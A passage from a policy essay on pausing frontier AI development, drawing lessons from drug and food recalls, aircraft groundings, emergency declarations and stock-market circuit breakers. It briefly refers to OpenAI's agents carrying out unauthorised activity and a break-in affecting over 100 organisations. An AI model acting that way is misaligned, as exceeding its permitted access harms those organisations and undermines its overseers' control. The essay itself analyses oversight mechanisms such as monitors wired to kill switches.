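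OpenAI was under a lot of pressure by the time it announced its more expensive halts in August. Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. The following week, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the U.S. government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

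How much this pressure mattered is unclear from the timing, because the same break-in that alarmed Congress also gave OpenAI's engineers a good reason to stop. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them might sue, so OpenAI would want to prevent more break-ins even if it cared only about its finances. The shelving of GPT-6.1 suggests that employees also had influence.

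Anthropic's delay in November is stronger evidence of willingness to halt, because it followed no particular incident. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but the company had been public for only 11 days and its share price had been volatile.

Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and that he thinks self-regulation isn't enough because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

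In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but sometimes acts because circumstances force it to, in ways outsiders can't easily see. He also doubts Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, because Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out.

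The record supports a modest version of the optimistic view. These two companies have stopped work that wasn't yet earning money, usually for days or weeks, after a scare and sometimes before one. The record is much weaker evidence that they would withdraw a profitable model or stop for long enough to lose their lead.

### Pausing together

Developers could lose less to competitors by pausing together. Suppose two developers are each considering a six-week pause. If one pauses alone, it loses $2 billion and its rival gains $1.5 billion. If both pause, each loses $200 million. Each developer's pause also makes an industry-wide disaster less likely, which is worth $400 million to both of them.

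If both developers pause, each is $600 million better off than if neither does. But a developer that continues while the other pauses gains $1.9 billion, and the one that pauses alone loses $1.6 billion. Each therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does.

Verification can change this. Suppose these gains and losses build up evenly over the six weeks, and each developer resumes work as soon as it catches the other cheating. A developer then gains from cheating only if it can hide the cheating for more than about 13 days. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 22 days after its September pause ended, so a rival relying on announcements would have found out too late.

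Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees could shorten that delay. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but thezvi says AI companies haven't given evaluators all the access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Competition law is another obstacle. American courts often treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits, and a joint pause in training could look like such an agreement. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing. According to Lawfare, the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

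Another Lawfare article proposes that Congress protect safety cooperation, perhaps by copying the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

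Antitrust guidance would probably help more with shared research than with a pause. It wouldn't stop private companies from suing, and courts applying the rule of reason mainly consider benefits to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. An exemption passed by Congress would protect developers better from lawsuits, but it would need to be narrow. Otherwise, leading companies could use safety as an excuse to delay products together and keep prices high.

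Amodei has asked for limited exemptions of this kind, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. He prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would have to show that it was safe before taking it further. If a law set the checkpoints, developers wouldn't need to agree with each other on them, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

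But American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week pause that China ignored would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it.

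## Emergency powers that regulators hold and seldom use

An AI company may halt its own work partly because it expects the government to step in if it doesn't. Regulators of medicines, food and aircraft have held emergency powers for decades and rarely used them. Their records offer some evidence of whether seldom-used powers influence companies.

### The big stick and the pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a severe sanction held in reserve makes milder ones work. A company that knows its regulator could shut it down will take a warning letter seriously, so the regulator seldom has to go further. In the earlier *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite called such regulators "Benign Big Guns" because their severe powers allow them to use a mild approach.

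A severe sanction isn't enough by itself, because a regulator that can only close a factory won't do so over a missing safety record, and the factory's owner knows it. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed an enforcement pyramid. *Brief book review responsive regulation transcending the deregulation debate* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020) explains that the regulator starts with persuasion, moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, and ends with criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. It moves up the pyramid when a company resists and back down when the company cooperates. This works only if the regulator is able and willing to use the most severe sanctions.

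Starting at the base can also help the regulator judge which systems are dangerous. The regulator in the earlier example puts the chance of an emergency at 4% and would rather not order a halt. Suppose it first tells developers to fix the flaw. If 80% of those with a dangerous system ignore the instruction, compared with 10% of those with a safe one, the chance of an emergency among the developers that ignore it is 25%, which is easily enough to justify a halt.

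Critics doubt that regulators can move up the enforcement pyramid as the theory describes. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, point out that the theory assumes officials can choose the right enforcement style, apply it and control its side effects. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, officials need guidance or training to use so much discretion well. Otherwise they may enforce inconsistently or favour some companies. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, object that gradual escalation may not be feasible when the risk is catastrophic, because the regulator may need to start near the top of the pyramid.

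There is less evidence about the theory than its popularity suggests. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, noted that researchers had rarely tested it as a whole. Two studies test parts of it:

- *Regulation enforcement* used mining data from 2004 to 2009. Higher penalties didn't make mines safer at the existing rate of inspections, but more frequent inspections at those higher penalties significantly reduced accidents.
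- Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. An additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took notice. Sanctions that cost no money had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection did much less than an extra fine.

The mills had to report their own discharges regularly, so the regulator already knew about most violations, whereas a mine can hide a hazard until an inspector arrives. This difference may explain why the studies seem to disagree about inspections. Both results suggest that a severe penalty deters companies only if they expect the regulator to find out and then act. The mill study also suggests that sanctioning one company can make others more careful, which is a reason not to leave severe penalties unused for too long.

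Braithwaite later narrowed the claim. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* concludes that the "benign big gun" fails as a general theory of social action. It cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and less effective when a violent faction accompanied it. That evidence isn't about company regulation, but it does show that a more frightening threat isn't always more effective.

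### The drug suspension of 1977

Since 1962 American law has allowed the cabinet secretary responsible for health to suspend a drug immediately if it poses an "imminent hazard". The secretary can't delegate the decision, and no secretary used the power in the first 15 years.

The first use concerned phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause an often fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood. *Memorandum and Order*, Corcoran's court ruling on the suspension, sets out the sequence. An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market in October 1976. A consumer group, the Health Research Group, petitioned for an emergency suspension on 22 April 1977. The FDA began the ordinary withdrawal procedure in May and held a public hearing on the petition. The secretary ordered the suspension on 25 July and gave doctors and patients 90 days before general sales ended.

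The FDA estimated that phenformin was killing between four and 60 patients a month. At that rate, 36 to 540 people died in the nine months between the committee's recommendation and the order. The emergency power was slow, but it probably saved lives, because the ordinary procedure could have taken another six to 12 months.

Judge Corcoran upheld the suspension against doctors and patients who argued that a danger officials had known about for so long couldn't be imminent. He replied that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary procedure could finish, even without a sudden crisis. He also accepted the 90-day delay and a plan to keep supplying the few patients who needed the drug. The ruling should have made the power easier to invoke, because it settled that an official could act on disputed evidence and phase the halt in.

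Even so, phenformin appears to be the only drug that a secretary has suspended in this way. The precedent may have discouraged later suspensions. In the 1980s Secretary Margaret Heckler declined to suspend two anti-inflammatory drugs, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that she compared the death rate from two blood disorders linked to the drugs with the rates in the phenformin decision and found it too low to justify suspension. She asked for new label warnings instead.

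### Three notices and one recall order

Before 2011, the FDA generally had to either persuade a company to recall contaminated food or go to court. The Food Safety Modernization Act gave it the power to order a recall of any food except infant formula, which had its own rules. Before ordering one, the FDA must find a "reasonable probability" that the food is contaminated or wrongly labelled in a way that breaks the law, and that it will cause serious harm or death to people or animals.

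The procedure resembles a small pyramid. The FDA first formally offers the company the chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses or misses the deadline, the FDA can order it to stop distribution at once. The company can have an informal hearing within two days, after which the FDA can order the recall. HBW Insight's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018) reports that officials expected to issue few orders because the threat could be as powerful as an order, which is almost exactly what Ayres and Braithwaite argue.

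The FDA has started this process three times in the years for which figures are available:

| Company and product | Formal notice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Kasel, pet treats | 2013 | Voluntary recall |
| USPlabs, diet supplements | 6 November 2013 | Voluntary recall three days later |
| Triangle Pharmanaturals, kratom products | 30 March 2018 | No reply within 24 hours, so the FDA ordered a recall |

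Food Safety News' *FDA Reports Only One Use of Mandatory Recall Authority To Date* describes the Kasel salmonella case. CIDRAP's *Tainted kratom prompts first mandatory FDA food product recall* confirms that Triangle was the third company to receive a mandatory recall notice and the first to receive a recall order. The FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* lists no uses for fiscal year 2024, and its reports for 2019 to 2022 also list none.

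USPlabs is the clearest example of a company responding to the threat of a mandatory recall. The FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015) describes an outbreak of liver disease in which at least 47 people went to hospital, three had liver transplants and one died. On 11 October 2013 the FDA warned USPlabs that it was selling an ingredient without the required evidence of safety. Nearly four weeks later the company still hadn't recalled the products, but it did so three days after the formal notice. The notice also contained new evidence linking the supplements to the disease, so the threat may not have been the only reason for the recall.

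More recent cases are less encouraging. In March 2026 the FDA and other agencies announced an investigation into *E. coli* infections linked to Raw Farm, a Californian producer of unpasteurised milk and cheese. Nine people had fallen ill, more than half of them children aged five or under. The FDA asked for a recall but never ordered one. The owner, Mark McAfee, refused for three weeks before recalling some of the cheese "under protest", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Amid E. coli outbreak, California-based Raw Farm voluntarily recalls cheddar cheese* (2026).

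McAfee complained that a public warning was "enough to have stores kick you out". If he's right, this mild measure worked because it frightened his customers, whether or not a recall order backed it. He also pointed out that tests hadn't found the bacteria in his products. But Associated Press' *Raw dairy farm recalls some cheese products as FDA investigates E. coli* (2026) reports that seven of the eight patients interviewed had consumed Raw Farm products, and that genetic tests pointed to a common source. By comparison, the FDA sent USPlabs a formal notice in 2013 when 27 of 46 patients were known to have taken its supplement. Food Safety Magazine reports that members of Congress asked why the FDA hadn't ordered a Raw Farm recall, and whether the health secretary's relationship with the company had influenced the agency.

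Two more companies refused recalls in October, and the FDA responded to both with public warnings. One sold smoked fish that it had produced without controls against botulism, according to Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk* (2026). The other, Darwin's, sold cat food that had tested positive for salmonella. Food Safety News' *FDA issues another warning against Darwin's pet food* (2026) reports that Darwin's has had six contamination cases since 2023 and that the Justice Department had already asked a court in August to close the company. The government was therefore willing to seek a much harsher sanction than a recall, yet it did not use its power to order one.

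The FDA's annual reports can't show this pattern, because they count a public warning only if a formal notice came first. In those reports, a year with several refusals and no notices looks the same as a year in which every company cooperated.

The FDA also seldom uses its power over medical devices. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has ordered only four device recalls since 1990, because the procedure is slow and has many steps. This high invocation cost, *k*, discourages use. The food procedure takes only days, so the paperwork part of *k* can't fully explain why the FDA seldom uses that procedure either.

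### Grounding aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft type immediately, without a hearing. It has done so in some well-known cases, which varied widely in cost and in the strength of the evidence.

In May 1979 an engine tore off a DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and 273 people died. The FAA first ordered inspections. When these found more damage, it grounded all 138 American DC-10s for 37 days, starting on 6 June, 12 days after the crash. Investigators traced the damage mainly to a shortcut that some airlines had used when removing engines for maintenance. Inspecting the planes and banning the shortcut might have been enough, but the FAA couldn't have been sure of that in early June.

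The grounding of the Boeing 787 in January 2013 was quicker, and nobody had died. A battery caught fire in a parked plane in Boston, and nine days later another battery failed during a flight in Japan. Two Japanese airlines grounded their 787s, and the FAA followed the same day. The public cost, *C*, was fairly small, because airlines had only about 50 of the planes worldwide, six of them American. The 787 returned in April with a redesigned battery inside a steel enclosure. Investigators still hadn't established what had started the failures, but the FAA accepted that the new design would contain another failure.

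#### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals, and Boeing started work on new software. The FAA let the planes keep flying, even though its staff estimated a few weeks after the crash that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they expected to reach about 4,800 planes. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives published the estimate a year later.

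On 10 March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. That day the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the planes on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two crashes were similar. The American planes stayed on the ground for 20 months.

The FAA grounded the MAX two days after China did, but that delay did no harm, since no third plane crashed. The important delay was the four months after the first crash, when neither the FAA nor any other country's regulator grounded the plane. Most of the other regulators relied on the FAA's judgement because it had certified the MAX.

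The cost-loss rule helps to explain what went wrong. The figures here are rough:

- **Harm at stake.** Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. At about $10 million per life, close to the value American transport officials used, the 157 deaths add $1.6 billion. *L* was therefore about $20 billion.
- **Public cost.** Boeing expected to pay airlines about $8 billion for the grounding, or roughly $400 million a month. A grounding from the first crash to the date of the second would have cost about $1.7 billion.
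- **Threshold.** If a grounding would have prevented all the harm and *k* was zero, it was justified if the chance of a second crash in those months was above about 8.5%.

The FAA's estimate implies only about a 1% chance of a second crash before 10 March, because few of the 4,800 planes were in service yet. That would make it seem reasonable to keep the MAX flying, but the type had already crashed once in 17 months with a much smaller fleet. If it had kept crashing at that rate, the chance would have been slightly over a half. One crash is a poor basis for a rate, and the new instructions should have helped. Still, a grounding would have been justified if the true chance was at least a sixth of that rough figure.

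The FAA's estimate assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react correctly, which the Lion Air crew had failed to do. Because *C* was high, the decision depended on this assumption. If only 50 planes had been affected, as in the 787 case, even a small risk could have justified a grounding. The FAA also faced a high *k*, although the legal procedure was easy. It would have had to admit that it had certified a dangerous plane, and to ground the best-selling product of one of America's largest exporters before any other regulator did. Once dozens of countries had acted, the FAA faced more blame for not grounding the MAX than for grounding it.

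An early grounding might also have lasted longer than four months, because engineers later found other faults. That would raise *C*, though finding those faults sooner would have been a benefit.

The FAA has acted faster since then. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 planes the next day, although nobody had died. In November 2025 it grounded the MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, four days after an engine separated from one in a fatal crash in Kentucky.

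### Governments that declare emergencies often

Regulators usually gain little from an emergency order, whereas a president who declares a state of emergency may gain powers such as censoring the press or ruling without parliament.

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied how the rules for declaring an emergency affect how often governments declare one. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt recorded who may declare an emergency, who has to approve it and what extra powers it brings, so that they could compare how hard it is to declare an emergency with how much power the government gains. At least 137 countries had a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014, so governments use these powers much more than the FDA uses its own.

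*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018) compares these rules with countries' actual declarations. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the rules matter, broadly as expected if governments weigh costs against benefits, but that emergencies over natural disasters followed a different pattern from those over political unrest. This kind of comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, because a country that expects frequent crises may write a constitution that makes declarations easy.

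In their working paper *You Don't Always Get What You'd Expect*, Bjørnskov and Voigt examine whether emergency powers help in natural disasters. They found that, after controlling for a disaster's severity, more people died where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers, and the result was worse where declaring an emergency was easy. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power.

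An AI halt power could resemble either kind. An official who can only switch a model off gains little by doing so. But the June order against Claude Fable 5 ended with Anthropic promising, among other things, to give the government early access to new models. If officials can win concessions like these by ordering a halt, they have a reason to order one even when the danger is small, and a low *k* becomes riskier.

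### Telling an effective power from a dead one

An emergency power may go unused because it deters the conduct it targets, because no emergency arises, or because regulators are afraid to use it. Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish these explanations.

The first is how companies respond to warnings. If the threat works, they should comply more often or more quickly after a warning that could lead to an order than after an ordinary request. The second is whether serious harm occurred while officials had grounds to act and didn't. That judgment should rest on what they knew at the time, since almost any disaster looks predictable afterwards. The third is whether officials used the power when the conditions for using it were plainly met.

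| Power | After a warning | Harm left unanswered | Used when plainly triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food recall | Two of three companies complied after a formal notice | Three refusals in 2026 led to no reported order | Yes in 2018, doubtful in 2026 |
| Drug suspension | Makers of phenformin opposed it | Months of deaths before the 1977 order | Once, and late |
| Aircraft grounding | Airlines sometimes act first | Second 737 MAX crash | Yes in 1979, 2013, 2024 and 2025; arguably not in 2018 |

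Use in a clear case is the most informative of the three. Companies may comply with a warning because they fear lawsuits or lost customers, so compliance alone proves little about the power. If officials fail to act in a clear case, other companies learn that they can ignore the threat. If no clear case has arisen, nobody can tell whether the power works.

The FAA's power to ground aircraft clearly still works. It failed once, with serious consequences, and the FAA has since used it promptly. The FDA's power to suspend drugs seems nearly defunct, though the agency can often get a drug withdrawn by other means. Its food recall power falls between the two. It worked well when the FDA sent formal notices, but companies that see others refuse a recall without being ordered to carry it out have less reason to fear an order. A single prompt order might restore much of the power's effect.

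### How AI differs from drugs and aircraft

Drug and aircraft regulators can count deaths per thousand patients or crashes per plane. Even then, the FDA's estimate of deaths from phenformin ranged from four to 60 a month. The agency could still act, because even four was too many. For a new AI model, the low end of a reasonable estimate may be no harm, so officials can't avoid arguing over probabilities in the same way.

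Aviation regulators have also learned from their mistakes. The failure to ground the MAX led to 157 deaths, and the FAA acted faster in 2024. A regulator that wrongly left a very dangerous AI system running might not get a second chance. The third part of the test could then come too late to be useful, so smaller unanswered incidents and compliance after warnings matter more when judging an AI halt power.

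Other countries can also help less with AI than they did with the MAX. Dozens of aviation authorities could ban the MAX from their own airspace, and their decisions made it easier for the FAA to act. Foreign governments can restrict an American model in their own markets, but usually only the United States can make the developer stop running it. A foreign ban might still lower *k* for American officials by showing that others take the danger seriously.

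The enforcement pyramid suits AI better than food in one respect. An AI regulator would deal repeatedly with perhaps ten frontier developers, each of which would notice how it treated the others, whereas the FDA oversees a vast number of food companies and will rarely deal with many of them. If a developer kept poor records or skipped tests, the AI regulator could move up the pyramid over months. It wouldn't have time to do that during an attack by AI agents that lasted only a few days, so developers would have to believe that it was willing to start at the top.

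## Automatic trading halts in financial markets

The FAA was slow to ground the 737 MAX partly because an official had to take the blame for doing it. On American stock exchanges, nobody has to make that decision in one kind of emergency. If share prices fall far enough in a day, a rule that the exchanges adopted in advance stops trading everywhere. The invocation cost, *k*, is then close to zero, because the arguments about when to halt took place beforehand.

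### The American circuit breaker

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies' share prices, fell by 22.6%. The next day, heavy selling stopped trading in many companies' shares, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. A presidential task force concluded that planning such halts would be far better than leaving them to "chaos and system failure".

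The exchanges adopted a market-wide circuit breaker in 1988. It was triggered when the Dow fell by a fixed number of points, so as share prices rose, smaller percentage falls could halt trading. A fall of 250 points was 12% of the index in 1988 but 4.5% by July 1996. The exchanges raised the triggers in early 1997, but not by enough to restore the original percentages.

| Rules from | First trigger | Second trigger | Third trigger |
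|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%): 1 hour | 400 points (19%): 2 hours | None |
| 1997 | 350 points (about 5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (about 8.5%): 1 hour | None |
| 1998 | 10%: up to 1 hour | 20%: up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day after 2 p.m. | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

The circuit breaker stopped trading for the first time on 27 October 1997. The American securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the day in *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, which by then was a fall of only 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market half an hour early.

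SEC staff concluded that the triggers were too low. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and none of the firms the staff interviewed reported panic selling by customers. Most firms waited for the first halt to end and found it harmless but not very useful.

In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage triggers, the lowest at 10%. Halts would now be very rare, as the SEC had noted that triggers of 10% and 20% would have stopped trading in only two market events since 1915. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. Regulators approved the present levels in 2012, after this crash and an earlier halt that had seemed unnecessary.

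The exchanges now measure the fall in the S&P 500, a broader index, from the previous day's close. The 7% and 13% triggers apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can stop trading only once a day. After 15 minutes, the exchange that lists each share holds an auction to match the waiting orders at a single price, and normal trading resumes without anyone having to show that the danger has passed.

The 7% trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The times and falls below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and advisers from financial firms. The market opens at 9:30 a.m.

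| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 shares stopped trading on time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The slowest step was stopping futures trading, which was done manually. Staff at the main futures exchange in Chicago learned of each halt on a conference call and took about a minute to stop trading there. About 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays over the four days.

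Whether the halts calmed the market is less clear. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to, without causing harm. In its order making the rules permanent (Federal Register, 2022), the SEC agreed that the halts didn't seem to have caused harm but called the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Prices usually swing most just after the market opens, so they might have settled anyway. Three of the four halts also came so early that there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with.

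### The magnet effect

China's stock market circuit breaker was in force for four trading days. The authorities proposed it after the main Shanghai index lost more than 40% in the summer of 2015, and introduced it at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the first halt began at 1:12 p.m. The market closed for the day at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*. On 7 January, the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m. DW reports that the index's loss then reached 7% after only one more minute of trading. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the mechanism wasn't the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according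 to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

One explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to act before it and so bring it closer. Suppose the index is down 4.5%, a 5% fall triggers a halt, and an investor is thinking of selling later in the day. If the halt comes first, the investor will be stuck with the shares while the news gets worse. Selling now is safer, but it pushes the index closer to the trigger and gives the next investor the same reason to hurry.

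*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market that has a circuit breaker with an identical one that doesn't. Investors in the model dislike holding shares they can't sell during a halt, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers. As the market nears the trigger, prices swing more violently and the probability of a halt rises at an accelerating rate.

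To test the model, the researchers used individual trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment. As the distance shrank, trading increased, prices became more volatile and further falls became more likely, as the model predicts. A big advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on the few days when trading stopped. But prices also tend to become more volatile after large falls in markets without circuit breakers, so some of the pattern may have another cause.

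The evidence from 1997 for a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as a halt approaches because traders rush to sell, is mixed. Shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.01% a minute in the morning, 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, and 0.10% a minute before the second. However, the Dow had come within seven points of the first trigger at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered by about 70 points. The firms that SEC staff interviewed were much surer of the effect at the second trigger, where nearly all of them said it was strong. The second halt could keep them from trading until the next day, whereas the first meant a wait of half an hour.

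Two studies of China offer limited support for the theory. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that hit their individual price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong once the index was within 3% of the circuit breaker's trigger, but the sample was small. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts of 4 and 7 January failed to stabilise the market and delayed prices from adjusting to news. With only two days to study, the effect of the halts is hard to separate from that of the bad news.

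Researchers also disagree about March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts rather than rush to trade. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices had fallen faster as they approached the trigger. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* looked mainly at what happened after the halts, comparing changes in affected shares with those in a control group. Volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the study concluded that the halts helped overall.

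The Working Group argued that there was no magnet effect because prices kept falling after the halt and settled at levels unrelated to either trigger. This is fairly good evidence against a magnet effect at the 13% trigger, which the market never reached. It is weak evidence against one at the 7% trigger, since traders could have rushed to sell before the halt and still found reasons to sell after it.

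The distance between triggers may explain much of the disagreement. The trigger that ended trading for the day was two percentage points beyond the first in China and less than three points beyond it in October 1997. The market reached it all three times the first trigger was hit. In March 2020 the second trigger was six points beyond the first and would have caused only another 15-minute pause. The market hit the first trigger four times that month and never reached the second. Seven halts in two countries are too few to prove this explanation, but the pattern fits the theory that traders mostly fear long halts that are close to being triggered.

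Hui Chen, one of the model's authors, told MIT Sloan, his business school, that a market with larger everyday swings needs a higher trigger. He would also look for direct signs that trading had broken down instead of relying on price alone. He saw no obvious signs of a breakdown in March 2020 and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, which uses another model, suggests that a trigger based on volatility instead of price would weaken the magnet effect.

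### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A market-wide circuit breaker can't stop one malfunctioning firm if overall prices hardly move. On 1 August 2012, for example, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because its software malfunctioned.

Knight used an automatic router to send customers' orders to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function that nobody was meant to use. Knight installed new code incorrectly in late July, and on 1 August some incoming orders set off the old function. The SEC found that the router then couldn't detect when it had filled an order, so it kept buying or selling. In 45 minutes it sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212. According to the SEC's order against Knight, the firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that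 it would have to buy back.

Knight had a strong financial reason to stop because it bore the loss itself. But Investment Executive reports that Knight failed to act on automatic emails about the fault before the market opened. Once trading began, its technology staff looked for the cause while the router continued to send orders. Knight also had a tool for monitoring its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the tool wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. The tool therefore couldn't stop the router when Knight exceeded its financial limits.

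American rules already required better controls. The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010 to stop brokers from endangering themselves and the wider market. A broker's controls must deal with erroneous and duplicate orders and with orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. A broker needs an automatic block to comply, though the rule doesn't specifically require a kill switch. The SEC's case against Knight was the first time it enforced the rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 million*. The $12 million fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost.

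Since January 2018, European Union rules have required any firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the others. Exchanges must have their own kill function in case a firm can't cancel its orders.

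Knight needed to block new orders, which is what the American rule is for. Cancelling existing orders wouldn't have helped much, because the exchanges were filling most of them almost at once. An AI developer similarly needs to be able to stop an agent from taking new actions as well as cancel the tasks it has already scheduled.

### Automatic triggers for AI

Some published proposals for AI use preset triggers. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggest that a developer should pause certain work whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear about the result and pause related work, and all would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In the strictest version, the law would require this. Nobody would weigh the drawbacks of pausing at the time, but someone would still have to run the tests and interpret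 the results.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term "circuit breaker", but for a training method that disrupts the internal activity leading to a harmful answer before the model can finish it. This could prevent a dangerous answer, but it wouldn't shut down the system.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms that staff can't dismiss comes closer to a trading halt. A fully automatic version would cut off an agent as soon as it contacted an unapproved address, copied an unusually large amount of data, or crossed some other measurable limit. Knight's failure shows why the monitor has to be connected to the off switch.

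A short pause would also make false alarms much cheaper. In the earlier example, halting on the first monitor's alarm stopped 999 safe systems over 100,000 system-weeks, at a cost of $595 million each. Suppose the first alarm instead triggers a 15-minute pause costing $1 million, and a full halt follows only if the second monitor also raises an alarm. The 1,089 pauses would cost about $1.1 billion and avoid 989 false halts costing about $588 billion. The second monitor would miss nine real emergencies, costing up to $90 billion, but the savings would still far exceed the costs. This assumes that the second monitor can report within 15 minutes and that no harm occurs during the pause.

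American exchanges have also revised their triggers. The SEC's 2022 order requires them to report on any halt within six months and to review the rules after a 5% fall in the market. AI laws could include a similar duty, because fixed thresholds go out of date. As computing gets cheaper, for example, increasingly powerful systems could fall below the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold for training costs unless officials updated it.

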